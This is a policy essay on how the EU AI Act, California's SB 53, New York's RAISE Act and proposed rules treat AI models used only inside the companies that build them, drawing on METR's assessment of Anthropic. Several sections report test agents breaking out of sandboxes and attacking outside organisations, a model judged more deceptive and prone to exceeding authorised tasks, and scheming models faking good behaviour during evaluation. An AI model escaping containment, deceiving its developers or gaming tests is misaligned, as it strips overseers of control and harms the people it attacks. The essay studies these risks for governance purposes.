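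Recital 97, part of the EU AI Act's explanatory introduction, deals with internal use most directly. It treats a company's model as being on the market if the company builds the model into its own system and puts that system into service. But it excludes a company's use of its own model for "purely internal processes" that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. It also says that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties, which weakens the exclusion for the strongest models.

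*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, did not settle the question. It changed other parts of Articles 2 and 3 but left both research exemptions and the definitions of the two triggers unchanged.

### Two readings of internal use

*Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026) sets out both readings and leans towards the view that the Act covers internal use, but calls the question open. The broad reading rests on the point that a frontier model does little useful work on its own. To write a company's software, it needs access to code, computers and other tools, and connecting it to them creates a system. When staff in the EU start to use that system, the company has put it into service for its own use. Recital 97 then treats the model inside the system as being on the market, so the duties for models apply.

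Pistillo notes that the European Commission's guidelines list use for "internal processes" among their examples of placing a model on the market. Reading the EU AI Act to exclude such use would also be odd, because the Act would then cover a company's specialised internal systems but not its most capable ones.

The narrow reading relies on the wording of the articles. Legislators wrote "putting into service" for systems and left it out for models. Article 3(63)'s definition of a general-purpose model excludes any model that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before placing it on the market. Pistillo also acknowledges doubts about whether a tool that only employees can use is "on the market" in any natural sense. EU courts use recitals to interpret articles, not to override them, so recital 97 may be too weak a basis for extending Article 2.

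The broad reading seems stronger when the model is used for commercial work. A company could hardly call a model inessential to its products if the model wrote much of their code. The exclusion for internal processes better fits a model that drafts staff memos. Pistillo quotes that exclusion only in a footnote, but a company resisting the Commission would probably rely on it.

Whether the EU AI Act applies also depends on where people use the system and its output. A system that only staff in California use is not in service in the EU, but the Act can still apply if people in the EU use its output, for example when a European office receives its research results. A company could try to avoid the Act by keeping both the system and its results away from European staff.

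A company might instead claim that a model doing AI research is exempt as scientific research. Pistillo thinks this exemption is narrow, because recital 25 distinguishes scientific research from "product-oriented" research. The Act defines neither term, so Pistillo borrows a test from REACH, the EU's chemicals law. Under REACH, scientific research takes place in controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year, while product-oriented research can include full-scale production. By analogy, the exemption would cover a model that researchers deliberately train to misbehave in order to study it, but not a model used to make the next product cheaper to train.

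The analogy is only a starting point, because scientific research can be very large, as the Large Hadron Collider is, and a basic discovery about how neural networks learn may later improve a product. EU data protection law also counts technological development and privately funded research as scientific research, which gives companies a precedent for a broader exemption.

### What the Code of Practice adds before release

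Companies can sign and follow the voluntary Code of Practice to show that they meet the Act's duties for general-purpose models. Signatories agree to assess serious risks throughout a model's life, including during development. They also agree to continue developing or using a model only if they find the risks acceptable by criteria they largely set themselves.

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, learns most about a model when it goes on the market. The company must then submit a detailed Model Report, which includes test results and describes how the company has used the model, for example to develop other models. For a model that stays internal, Kwon and Casper find that the office mainly gets the company's general safety framework and reports of serious incidents.

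The Act also requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the 10²⁵ threshold. A provider can learn this before training ends, so officials may know that a model exists well before its release. But on the narrow reading, a company that never intends to release the model could argue that it is not the model's "provider" and does not have to notify the Commission.

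A company that will release a model must manage the model's risks during development, because the Act will cover that model. Pistillo warns that this duty does not establish that the Act also covers a model the company will never release.

### California and New York

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, treats public release and internal use separately. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning. A developer must publish a report on such a model's intended uses and restrictions by the time it deploys the model. A large developer, whose corporate group had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk. Neither requirement applies to internal use alone, because SB 53 defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, except when the main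 purpose is to develop or evaluate the model.

Other duties do cover internal use, though most apply only to large developers. These developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. The framework must also explain how they protect unreleased models from theft. "Catastrophic" here means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage.

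Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The summaries are exempt from public records requests, so the office may know about a model the public has never heard of.

All developers above the computing threshold, regardless of revenue, must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, including any that arise from internal use. Fines for large developers go up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can seek them in court. Developers may not punish safety staff who report serious dangers to the authorities.

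New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect on 1 January 2027, closely resembles the California law. According to Kwon and Casper, it shortens the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours but has no whistleblower protections. Large developers must register with a state office before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York, and renew the registration every two years. The law covers only models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in the state.

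Neither state requires developers to get permission before releasing a model. The cost of the rule, A in the model of a developer's decision, is mostly paperwork, which is tiny compared with the cost of training a frontier model. These two laws therefore give companies little reason to withhold a model.

### A federal bill tied to release

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act could have a larger effect. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced it in September 2025, and it was still a proposal when Kwon and Casper wrote in January 2026. The bill would require developers of advanced systems to take part in a Department of Energy evaluation programme and, on request, hand over code, training data and the model. It would bar developers that had not complied from deploying their systems.

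In the bill, "deploy" means to release a system outside the developer's custody, so the ban could not apply to a model that stays inside the company. The duty to cooperate might still apply if internal research counts as use "in interstate or foreign commerce", but the department would first have to find out that the model existed.

A federal law could also displace the state laws. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, and California can let developers follow a federal incident-reporting rule instead of its own if the federal rule is at least as strict.

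### Three gaps, checked against the texts

Kwon and Casper identify three weaknesses in how these laws treat internal use. One is unclear scope, which the EU dispute confirms. Kwon and Casper are more confident than Pistillo that the Act covers most internal models, but their argument relies on an earlier version of Pistillo's paper, so it is not an independent opinion.

Their criticism of California is partly right. SB 53 requires a company's framework to cover a review of safeguards before the company decides to use a model "extensively" inside, but it doesn't define the word, so a company could expand its use gradually without ever deciding that it had become extensive. But the word appears only in that provision. The duties to manage risk from internal use and to send summaries aren't limited to extensive use, so the ambiguity affects the timing of one review more than the scope of the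 law.

Another weakness is that the laws call for assessments at fixed moments, while a company can change an internal model every day. Kwon and Casper give the example of a model that passes an assessment in January and then gets new training and tools throughout February. Under the EU code, a company must update its Model Report when the model's capabilities change materially, but the company decides what is material, and many small changes may never qualify.

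The gap in California's law looks wider than Kwon and Casper suggest. They read SB 53 as letting each company define which changes to an internal model it must disclose, but the law's text applies that definition only to the public reports that accompany a release. No provision specifies which changes to an internal model require a new assessment, so the state has to rely on the company's own framework and the next summary.

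The most serious weakness is that regulators lack information about internal models. SB 53 does not give the Office of Emergency Services power to inspect a model or demand the test results behind a summary. A materially false statement about catastrophic risk is illegal, but officials would probably need an insider to tell them it was false. New York's register will list developers but not their internal models. Even regulators with stronger powers can request documents only if they know what to ask for.

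### One model, used for six months

Suppose a Californian company earns $2 billion a year from older models and has offices in New York and Dublin. It trains a new model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations. For six months, engineers in all three offices use the model to write code and design its successor. The company never sells the new model or shows it to outsiders.

| Law | Duties for the internal model | What officials learn |
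|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, broad reading | Risk assessment, security and incident reports; also a Model Report if the company follows the code | The model's abilities and test results |
| EU AI Act, narrow reading | None | Little or nothing |
| California's SB 53 | A published framework that covers internal use; risk summaries; incident reports | About two confidential summaries, or fewer on another schedule |
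| New York's RAISE Act, once in force | Much the same, plus registration | Confidential summaries and the developer's identity |
| Federal bill, as introduced | Cooperation with evaluators, if internal research counts as commerce | Whatever the Department of Energy knows to request |

None of these laws would require a public report on the model, because the company never releases it. EU law exempts the training period on either reading, unless the company is preparing the model for release. The scientific research exemption probably doesn't apply after training, because the company's engineers are building a commercial product.

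Small changes to the example would remove many of the duties. If the company had used 9 × 10²⁵ operations to train the model, the model would fall below the American thresholds but stay above the European one. These thresholds are based on the number of operations used in training, so a company that trains more efficiently can build a stronger model and have fewer duties.

If the company's revenue had been $400 million, it would still have to report critical incidents in California, but it would not have to provide the framework or the summaries. A well-funded start-up could therefore build a frontier model, use it only in-house and tell the state nothing unless there was a critical incident. Keeping the model off the market would also help the start-up stay below the revenue limit.

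The successor's release might reveal something about the older model. The EU code asks for a general description of how a company plans to develop a released model over the next six months, including with the help of other models. That description might mention the older model if the company still planned to use it. SB 53 does not require a release report to name the models that helped design the new one.

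### Europe's inquiries into escaped test agents

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic said that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. On 2 August the European Commission gained the power to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, though the duties had already applied for a year.

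Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the Commission was investigating both companies. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of that report, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), both had volunteered documents, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests for information. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Commission's requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. The security questions included whether models run in environments they can't break out of.

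*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in early December the Commission had only sent requests and was still assessing the replies, according to a spokesperson. It also cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open that month or in January. A company that breaks the rules can be fined up to 3% of its annual sales.

The AI Office could ask about these incidents because the companies had disclosed them. That supports Kwon and Casper's point about missing information, since a regulator might never have learned about an agent that misbehaved only on its developer's own computers. California's reporting duty might not have helped either. A break-in that injures nobody and causes less than $1 billion in damage is a critical incident there only in special cases, such as when the model deceives its developer to escape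 monitoring.

Lawyers who doubt the Commission's case argue that both incidents happened during testing, which the research exemption covers. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Article 2(8) exempts testing only before a model goes on the market or into service, so it would not cover tests of a model the company had already released. If the company released the model later, the Commission could argue that the duty to manage risk applied from the start of development. Its case would be weakest against a company that tested a model but never used or released it.

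## Is AI capability now building up inside the companies that make it?

Regulators can't easily find out what AI companies keep in-house, but in 2026 Anthropic let a group of outsiders examine its records. Its internal models were on average about two months ahead of its public ones between late February and late September, according to a calculation from the group's findings. So Anthropic does withhold some capability, but it is less clear that the gap is growing. Government restrictions explain only a small part of the gap.

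### What the outsiders saw

The outsiders came from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked on the study for 11 weeks, from August to October. The team interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. They did not try the unreleased models themselves and, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), did not ask to.

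METR controlled the conclusions of its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic could remove any non-public information before publication. The report discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that the details could help other developers speed up. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capability and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion about it. METR took no payment, though it used Anthropic's models for free, and one member of its team had turned down a job offer from the company.

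Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR would not have been surprised if the improvement were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The public part of the evidence is a set of scores on AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many tests into one scale. In METR's main analysis, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that this estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the tests are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. METR says the 1.4 figure may mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that other companies tune their models more closely to the tests.

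Including the unreleased models changed the result. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that an earlier estimate, made without the latest internal models, was about 1.7. The internal scores also make it harder to believe that there was just one jump, when Claude Mythos appeared, and no lasting change of pace, which someone could argue from the public models alone.

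### Five points, or about two months

METR's chart dates each internal model from the day most Anthropic employees could use it. In *If it's not safe for the public*, Brinton used the chart to compare the best internal model with the best public one on each day from late February to late September. The average gap was about 5 points, or 5.4 after allowing for the weeks in June when Anthropic had to withdraw its model Claude Fable 5.

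Points mean little without a rate of progress. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, reads the recent trend on METR's chart as about 29 points a year, so the average gap is

5 ÷ 29 × 12 ≈ 2.1 months

If progress is now 1.9 times as fast as before, the earlier rate was about 15.3 points a year. The table converts the gaps at both rates. The last row covers two internal models that dprkay thinks are variants of models Anthropic released.

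| Gap | Points | Months at 29 points a year | Months at 15.3 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 5 | 2.1 | 3.9 |
| Average, counting Fable 5's withdrawal | 5.4 | 2.2 | 4.2 |
| Two smaller gaps | 1.6–1.7 | 0.7 | 1.3 |

Faster progress can widen the gap between the capability a company has and the capability it has released, even if the company is no more reluctant to release its models. A company that always releases its models two months late would have had a gap of about 2.5 points at the old rate and has one of nearly 5 points at the new rate.

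This chart can't show whether that happened, because Brinton's comparison starts in late February 2026 and includes no earlier gap for comparison. Seven months of data from one company are enough to show that a gap existed, but not to establish a trend. The gap also varied a lot around the average. Anthropic kept Mythos from the general public for about four months, for example.

The two-month figure could easily be too low. A small team may use a model for weeks before most employees can. Tests also become less informative as models approach full marks, which would make the gap between the two best models look smaller. And the forecaster Peter Wildeford, in a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, points out that a company can run a model with far more computing power than its customers can afford. Even if everyone had the same model, its maker could do more with it. But the error bars on individual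 scores are wide, and dprkay warns that part of the pattern may be noise.

### Is internal use widening the lead?

In the model of a developer's decision, a company that learns from private use can increase its lead each round. METR's study is directly relevant because Anthropic's staff use the company's models to build the next ones. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thinks factors other than AI probably contributed a lot in late 2025. Researchers mostly described AI as helping people, with only early signs of models making important contributions on their own.

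Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much help this would imply. Cotra works for METR but took no part in the study and did not see the unredacted version. Capability depends on training compute and methods. If compute grows no faster than before, methods have to improve two or three times as fast for overall progress to double. Improving methods takes both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. If these count equally, doubling the pace of methods takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. After allowing for good ideas getting harder to find, Cotra arrives at a speed-up of perhaps ten times for each researcher.

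In informal polls on Slack, Anthropic's employees said that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. This figure's agreement with another estimate is weaker evidence than it appears, because the other estimate depends on a guess that labour and compute matter equally, and the polls relied on emoji votes, which METR considered very loose evidence.

nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that its author has kept adding to, has a different explanation. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, around the time of the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. AI agents were then too weak to be the cause. Anthropic's models showed a similar change about a year later. If AI assistance had caused a second acceleration, one might expect the best models overall to have sped up twice, but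 each company seems to have sped up once. Anthropic may simply have been late to adopt the same kind of large-scale training.

This objection seems strong for late 2025, and METR partly agrees with it for that period. It seems weaker for the months since, for which METR relies on evidence it can't publish. Anthropic's staff disagreed about the cause. One researcher quoted in the assessment preferred an explanation other than AI, but the company redacted it. If nostalgebraist is right, the case is also evidence about how long a lead lasts, because a rival reached the same pace within about a year.

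Because of the redactions, outsiders could not have worked out from the public version that Anthropic's models may already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version of the same document put the central estimate just under two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

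### Who held the models back?

At least four times in 2026, a company or the US government kept a strong model from the public. The reasons were quite different.

| Model | Who held it back, and why | Who could use it outside the company | Internal use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, from April | Anthropic, because of its hacking ability | Selected infrastructure providers | Continued |
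| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 12–30 June | The Commerce Department, after a report that users could get around the safeguards | Nobody at first; approved partners could use Mythos 5 from 26 June | Foreign staff needed a licence |
| GPT-5.6, from 26 June | OpenAI, at the government's request | A small group of partners | No limit reported |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, due in October | OpenAI, after disappointing safety tests | Nobody | Not known |

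Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. It gave the model to a handful of companies that run critical infrastructure, and committed $100 million to help them repair their systems. Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* stresses that no regulator could have required these steps, or stopped Anthropic from selling the model to everyone. So no rule required the longest of the delays. The simple model of a developer's decision doesn't account for this case, because it counts only the developer's own gains and losses, and Anthropic said it was worried about harm to other people.

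The June order was binding. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes a letter of 12 June that required a licence before any foreign person, anywhere, could access Fable or Mythos. Anthropic said it could not block only foreigners at short notice, so it switched both models off for all users. As with encryption in the 1990s, a control aimed at foreigners reduced what Americans could use.

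According to Mayer Brown, the order also covered foreign citizens employed by Anthropic in the United States. A second letter, on 26 June, exempted the company's foreign employees, along with approved partners and their foreign staff, but only for Mythos 5. Foreign staff apparently still needed a licence for Fable 5 until the order ended, which Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* dates to 30 June. American employees did not need a licence, but Anthropic's announcement that it had disabled the models for all users does not make clear whether those employees kept using them.

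The order was therefore partly a rule on research for up to 18 days, because it restricted which of Anthropic's engineers could use its best models to build new ones. The effect on research was probably unintended. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* noted that the government had published neither the order nor its reasons. Anthropic said the government was concerned about a method of bypassing the models' safety controls, a problem Anthropic considered minor and common to other companies' models.

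The order's legal basis was also doubtful. It counted the use of a model over the internet as an export, although the Commerce Department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not one. A customer with employees in Canada sued to have the order set aside.

Brinton's two averages give a rough measure of the order's effect. Counting Fable 5's withdrawal adds about 0.4 points to the average gap, which is five days of progress, or 7% of the total. The extra gap must have been several points while the order was in force, but it was too brief to explain much of the difference over seven months.

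The government treated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 more gently. Mayer Brown reports that a second developer, which it does not name, showed its new models to the government before launch and then, at the government's request, released them first to a small group of partners. The company called this a short-term step and expected wider release within weeks. The limited release was formally voluntary, but the government had just shown that it could shut down a rival's models worldwide, so OpenAI had a good reason to agree. Some withholding that looks like a company's own choice may be a response to a rule it expects.

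OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra looks more like a company applying its own standards. Reuters reported in September 2026, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, that the company had dropped the planned October release. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short in tests of alignment, meaning whether it does what its makers intend. According to the Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so customers waited about a month longer than planned for a new model.

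### Employees who doubt their models can be released

Those delays all ended, or led to a newer public model, within months. Some employees expect the next delays to last much longer. *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report based on more than two dozen sources, says that many people at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies' strongest internal models can be released safely. The sources describe these models as far more powerful than the public ones and hard, perhaps impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some think the problem can be fixed, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

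People at both companies are also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. One idea, which would make withholding a settled policy, is to keep the model inside the company and let outsiders benefit through products for business, science or mathematics.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company was responsible for its own use of its models as well as for what it released. The spokesperson added that Anthropic might slow down or hold back even if that hurt its business, and that it had already delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security.

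The sources are anonymous, and worried employees have more reason than others to talk to a reporter. "Far more powerful" is also hard to compare with an average gap of five points. Both accounts may still be right, because METR's data end two months before the Axios report, and an index of well-specified tasks could miss much of what alarmed the staff. There is also some public evidence of what unreleased models can do, since an Anthropic mathematician used one to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years.

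### How long can a company keep a lead?

The best evidence against lasting accumulation comes from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated that the best of them, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public closed model. If companies' internal models are another two months ahead of their public ones, a capability might reach anyone with enough computers about five months after a company develops it. This estimate is rough because it combines two indices and applies Anthropic's gap to the whole industry. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), Epoch AI found a longer lag in cybersecurity, the skill that had led Anthropic to hold Mythos back.

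Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos Preview seems to have given defenders some time to prepare, but little more. In an experiment described by Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, the open-weight model GLM 5.3 wrote working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It identified the flaws by analyzing repairs that had not yet reached users. This is easier than finding unknown flaws, as Mythos Preview could, but it means that part of the dangerous capability was available to anyone seven months after Anthropic withheld its model.

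Open weights spread only part of the capability. Running thousands of copies of a model takes a huge number of chips, and Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. The short lag of open models may also depend on companies continuing to release their models. If open developers learn partly by studying or copying the answers of public models, they will fall further behind when the best models stay private.

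Secrets leak as well. Soon after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, reports emerged that unauthorised users had gained access to it. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast that if American companies soon build an AI that can replace their human researchers, China will probably be able to steal the training methods and maybe the model itself. There is much less public evidence on how much has already been stolen. Staff who change jobs also take methods with them, and Anthropic's own founders came from OpenAI. No published figure shows how much this shortens a lead, but Anthropic's decision to redact its methods suggests it thinks they are worth copying.

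Companies also need customers. The researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed cited revenue as a reason to expect companies to release their models, and Anthropic now has public shareholders to satisfy. Some of the employees who spoke to Axios feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety, which suggests that they feel pressure to release models rather than withhold them. In November Anthropic's public model Claude Fable 5.2 set a new record of 174 on Epoch AI's index. Anthropic would be unlikely to have sold this model if it had decided to keep its progress to itself.

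In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, Patel (2026) expects this pressure to weaken. Releasing a model takes a lot of work that doesn't advance research, such as building safeguards, dealing with lawyers and teaching the model to make slides, and this work delays the next model. Patel also expects releases to become less popular as AI begins to replace office workers, which could provoke the government. A company that believes it is close to superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, would expect to earn much more by building it first than by selling its current model for a few more months.

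In the model's terms, V rises, S matters less and L grows, and at some point the company keeps its AI model to itself whatever the law requires. The argument is coherent, and METR's findings on internal use make its first step more plausible. But it also depends on a leading company being able to pay for its computers without selling its best product. Investors might finance that for a while, but they would be harder to persuade if rivals kept selling models nearly as good.

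### Do governments have models of their own?

State agencies and armed forces held much of the early lead in encryption and drones, but with AI, governments mostly have access to what companies have built. The US government saw GPT-5.6 before its launch, and the UK AI Security Institute has tested Claude Mythos 5. A tester can learn what a model does, but can't necessarily keep using it or build the next one. Just Security describes the US government as dependent on Anthropic, a company it was in an open dispute with. The Department of War had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in February.

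No government is publicly known to have trained a frontier model. This is not strong evidence that none has, since GCHQ kept public-key encryption secret for more than two decades. But training a frontier model takes a very large data centre and many scarce specialists, which are harder to hide than mathematical research. An agency that got a copy of a company's model, by contract or by theft, would not need to train one, and the public might not hear about it for years.

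## What could AI rules attach to besides public release?

In 2026 companies and the US government delayed the release of several AI models that the companies had already trained. Lawmakers could instead regulate an earlier stage, such as training a model or using it internally, or regulate the company as a whole. Several such proposals appeared in late 2026, some from the heads of companies that would have to obey them. One reason to consider these proposals is the argument that delaying release without other restrictions can make AI more dangerous.

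### How could a delay do harm?

*Beware delaying public deployment* describes a cycle in which a company uses a model internally to build a stronger one, releases the stronger one, and then uses that to build the next. The essay predicts that any takeover would happen after a release, whether the AI was pursuing its own goals or those of a few people. But the AI's goals would depend on the earlier model that helped build it, and a model capable of a takeover might fake good behaviour in a pre-release test or manoeuvre to get itself released. A company in a race would also be eager to use such a model, and a thief could release a stolen copy.

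There is good evidence that internal models help build their successors. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. Code volume is a poor measure of research, but METR's findings on Anthropic's pace support the same conclusion. It is less certain that a successor would inherit its builder's goals, since people still oversee the training and test the result.

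The essay also predicts that a large gap between internal and public AI capabilities would leave outsiders unprepared and concentrate power in one company. Frequent releases show people what AI can do while they still have time to react, and let many organisations use it for safety research or defence. According to the essay, releasing AI only to selected partners probably doesn't provide most of these benefits.

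Public release can also help criminals and terrorists. According to the essay, delaying release probably reduces this danger in the short term, has an unclear effect over the next one to five years, and is likely to do more harm than good in the long run, because society would have had less practice handling the risks. Biological attacks are probably harder to defend against than cyberattacks, but a model can refuse dangerous biology questions without hindering many defenders.

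According to the essay, the biggest downside of releasing a model is plausibly that it helps rival developers. Rivals can use a public model in their own research or train on its answers, which speeds up AI development and narrows the leading developer's advantage. Anthropic has begun trying safeguards that block such research.

The argument should persuade someone who worries mostly about misaligned AI or a small group seizing power, but someone who worries mostly about biological weapons in the next few years has good reason to keep supporting release delays. According to the essay, delaying release may still be a useful first step towards restricting internal use. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. The June export order restricted some of Anthropic's own engineers, but Anthropic kept using Mythos internally throughout the long delay to its release.

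### Safeguards before internal use

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, from January 2025, points out that an AI model can harm people who never use it, even before its release. Someone may steal the model, an employee may misuse it, or it may pursue goals of its own. METR recommended that companies test models for dangerous abilities before widespread internal use, monitor that use and protect whistleblowers.

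Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, turned similar ideas into a detailed plan. Before employees could use a highly advanced system, the company would test it for scheming, or covertly pursuing goals its makers do not share. Employees' level of access would depend on their need. A dedicated team and an oversight board would supervise internal use, and government agencies would receive information about the system before that use began. The plan is addressed to companies and suggests governments could offer access to energy and better security in return for the information.

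In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic chief executive Amodei (2026) proposes compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, and evaluators who work inside companies with employee-like access. He would put some of these measures into federal law. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators.

In the model of a developer's decision, private use had no compliance cost. These rules would add one, which reduces V and makes it less attractive to keep an AI model in-house. If the cost is small compared with V, the company will pay it and keep using the AI model privately. The rules may still do enough in that case, since their main purpose is to make internal use safer.

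A scheming model might detect that it was being tested and behave well until the test ended. Outside evaluators might find a problem but be unable to publish it, as Anthropic's redactions of METR's report suggest. An oversight board of company staff could give in to commercial pressure.

The closest historical case is the gene therapy trial that killed Jesse Gelsinger, in which federal reviewers depended on researchers to report problems. The comparison is limited because each gene therapy trial had a written protocol and a known list of patients, which inspectors could check afterwards. An AI company can change an internal model every day, and sabotage hidden in the model's successor might go unnoticed for months. But an evaluator inside the company could watch the work as it happened, which the gene therapy reviewers could not do.

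### Disclosure and shared access

A disclosure rule would let a company use its internal models as it liked, provided it told others what the models could do. METR argues that the public has a right to know about risks that companies impose on it, though not every technical detail. Stix and colleagues would limit the information to government agencies and other selected recipients. Either version would reduce surprise, which is part of the value of a secret lead.

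Disclosure helps a company's competitors. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published some of its internal measurements in November 2026. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him admitting that this gives competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand". A company under a legal duty to disclose might test its models half-heartedly and report low scores, or describe a new model as a minor update.

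British and American intelligence underestimated the Soviet biological weapons programme tenfold until an insider defected, which shows how badly outsiders can misjudge a secret capability when nobody inspects it. An AI company should be easier to check, because its employees can talk to a reporter without fleeing the country and courts can order it to hand over records. But it is harder to check in another way, because a few people can make an important change to a model, while the Soviet programme needed tens of thousands of staff.

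A stronger rule would require a company that uses a model internally to also offer it to researchers at rival companies. The company would then have less reason to race to build a superior research assistant, because its rivals could use it too. Some companies might spend their money on something else and wait for a competitor to build one. Officials would have to stop the owner from charging rivals an absurd price or giving them a weakened copy. Progress might still speed up at first, because companies that had fallen behind would get better tools.

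The publication of the RSA encryption method is the nearest precedent for shared access. MIT researchers mailed a report describing the method to anyone who asked, and readers could use it for as long as they liked. But rivals could use a shared AI model only while its owner kept it running, and they would not learn how to build it.

### A wait before the model helps to build its successor

Amodei's most discussed proposal is a waiting period. For perhaps 60 to 90 days after training a new frontier model, a company could not use it to make future models more capable. A company that builds a successor with a model is both using the model and doing research, so the wait would restrict both, as controls on drug trials do.

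The wait would remove the incentive to use a barely tested model immediately to develop the next one. If it applied to every American company, a careful developer would not fall behind a hasty American competitor. Some developers support slowing down in general. White, in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*, reports that major developers backed Amodei's call in September for slower progress.

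Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) describes the shorter period as a sign of investor pressure. Anthropic also postponed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027. Amodei said this freed staff for security work and helped the company fix more than 18,000 security issues.

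A waiting period delays research by much less than its own length, because the company keeps working with its previous model. Suppose the new model would make research 25% faster. In a 60-day wait, the company does work that would have taken 60 ÷ 1.25 = 48 days with the new model, so the wait delays its research by 12 days. Later models also arrive late, so the delays add up over several generations.

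Using a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a research group, Gould and Bostock (2026) estimated in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that a 60-day wait for each new model would delay superintelligence by about four months in total, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. These figures depend on the forecasting model's assumptions about how much each generation speeds up research. If new models speed it up more than assumed, each wait would cause a longer delay.

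Some critics consider this far too little. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) assumes that a self-improving AI might need six more generations to become extremely powerful. Six 14-day waits would delay this by at most 84 days, and only if all research stopped during them. In *Reacting to Dario’s "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter, so Lifland thinks an international agreement is probably necessary and wants AI research paused as soon as possible while governments negotiate. Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

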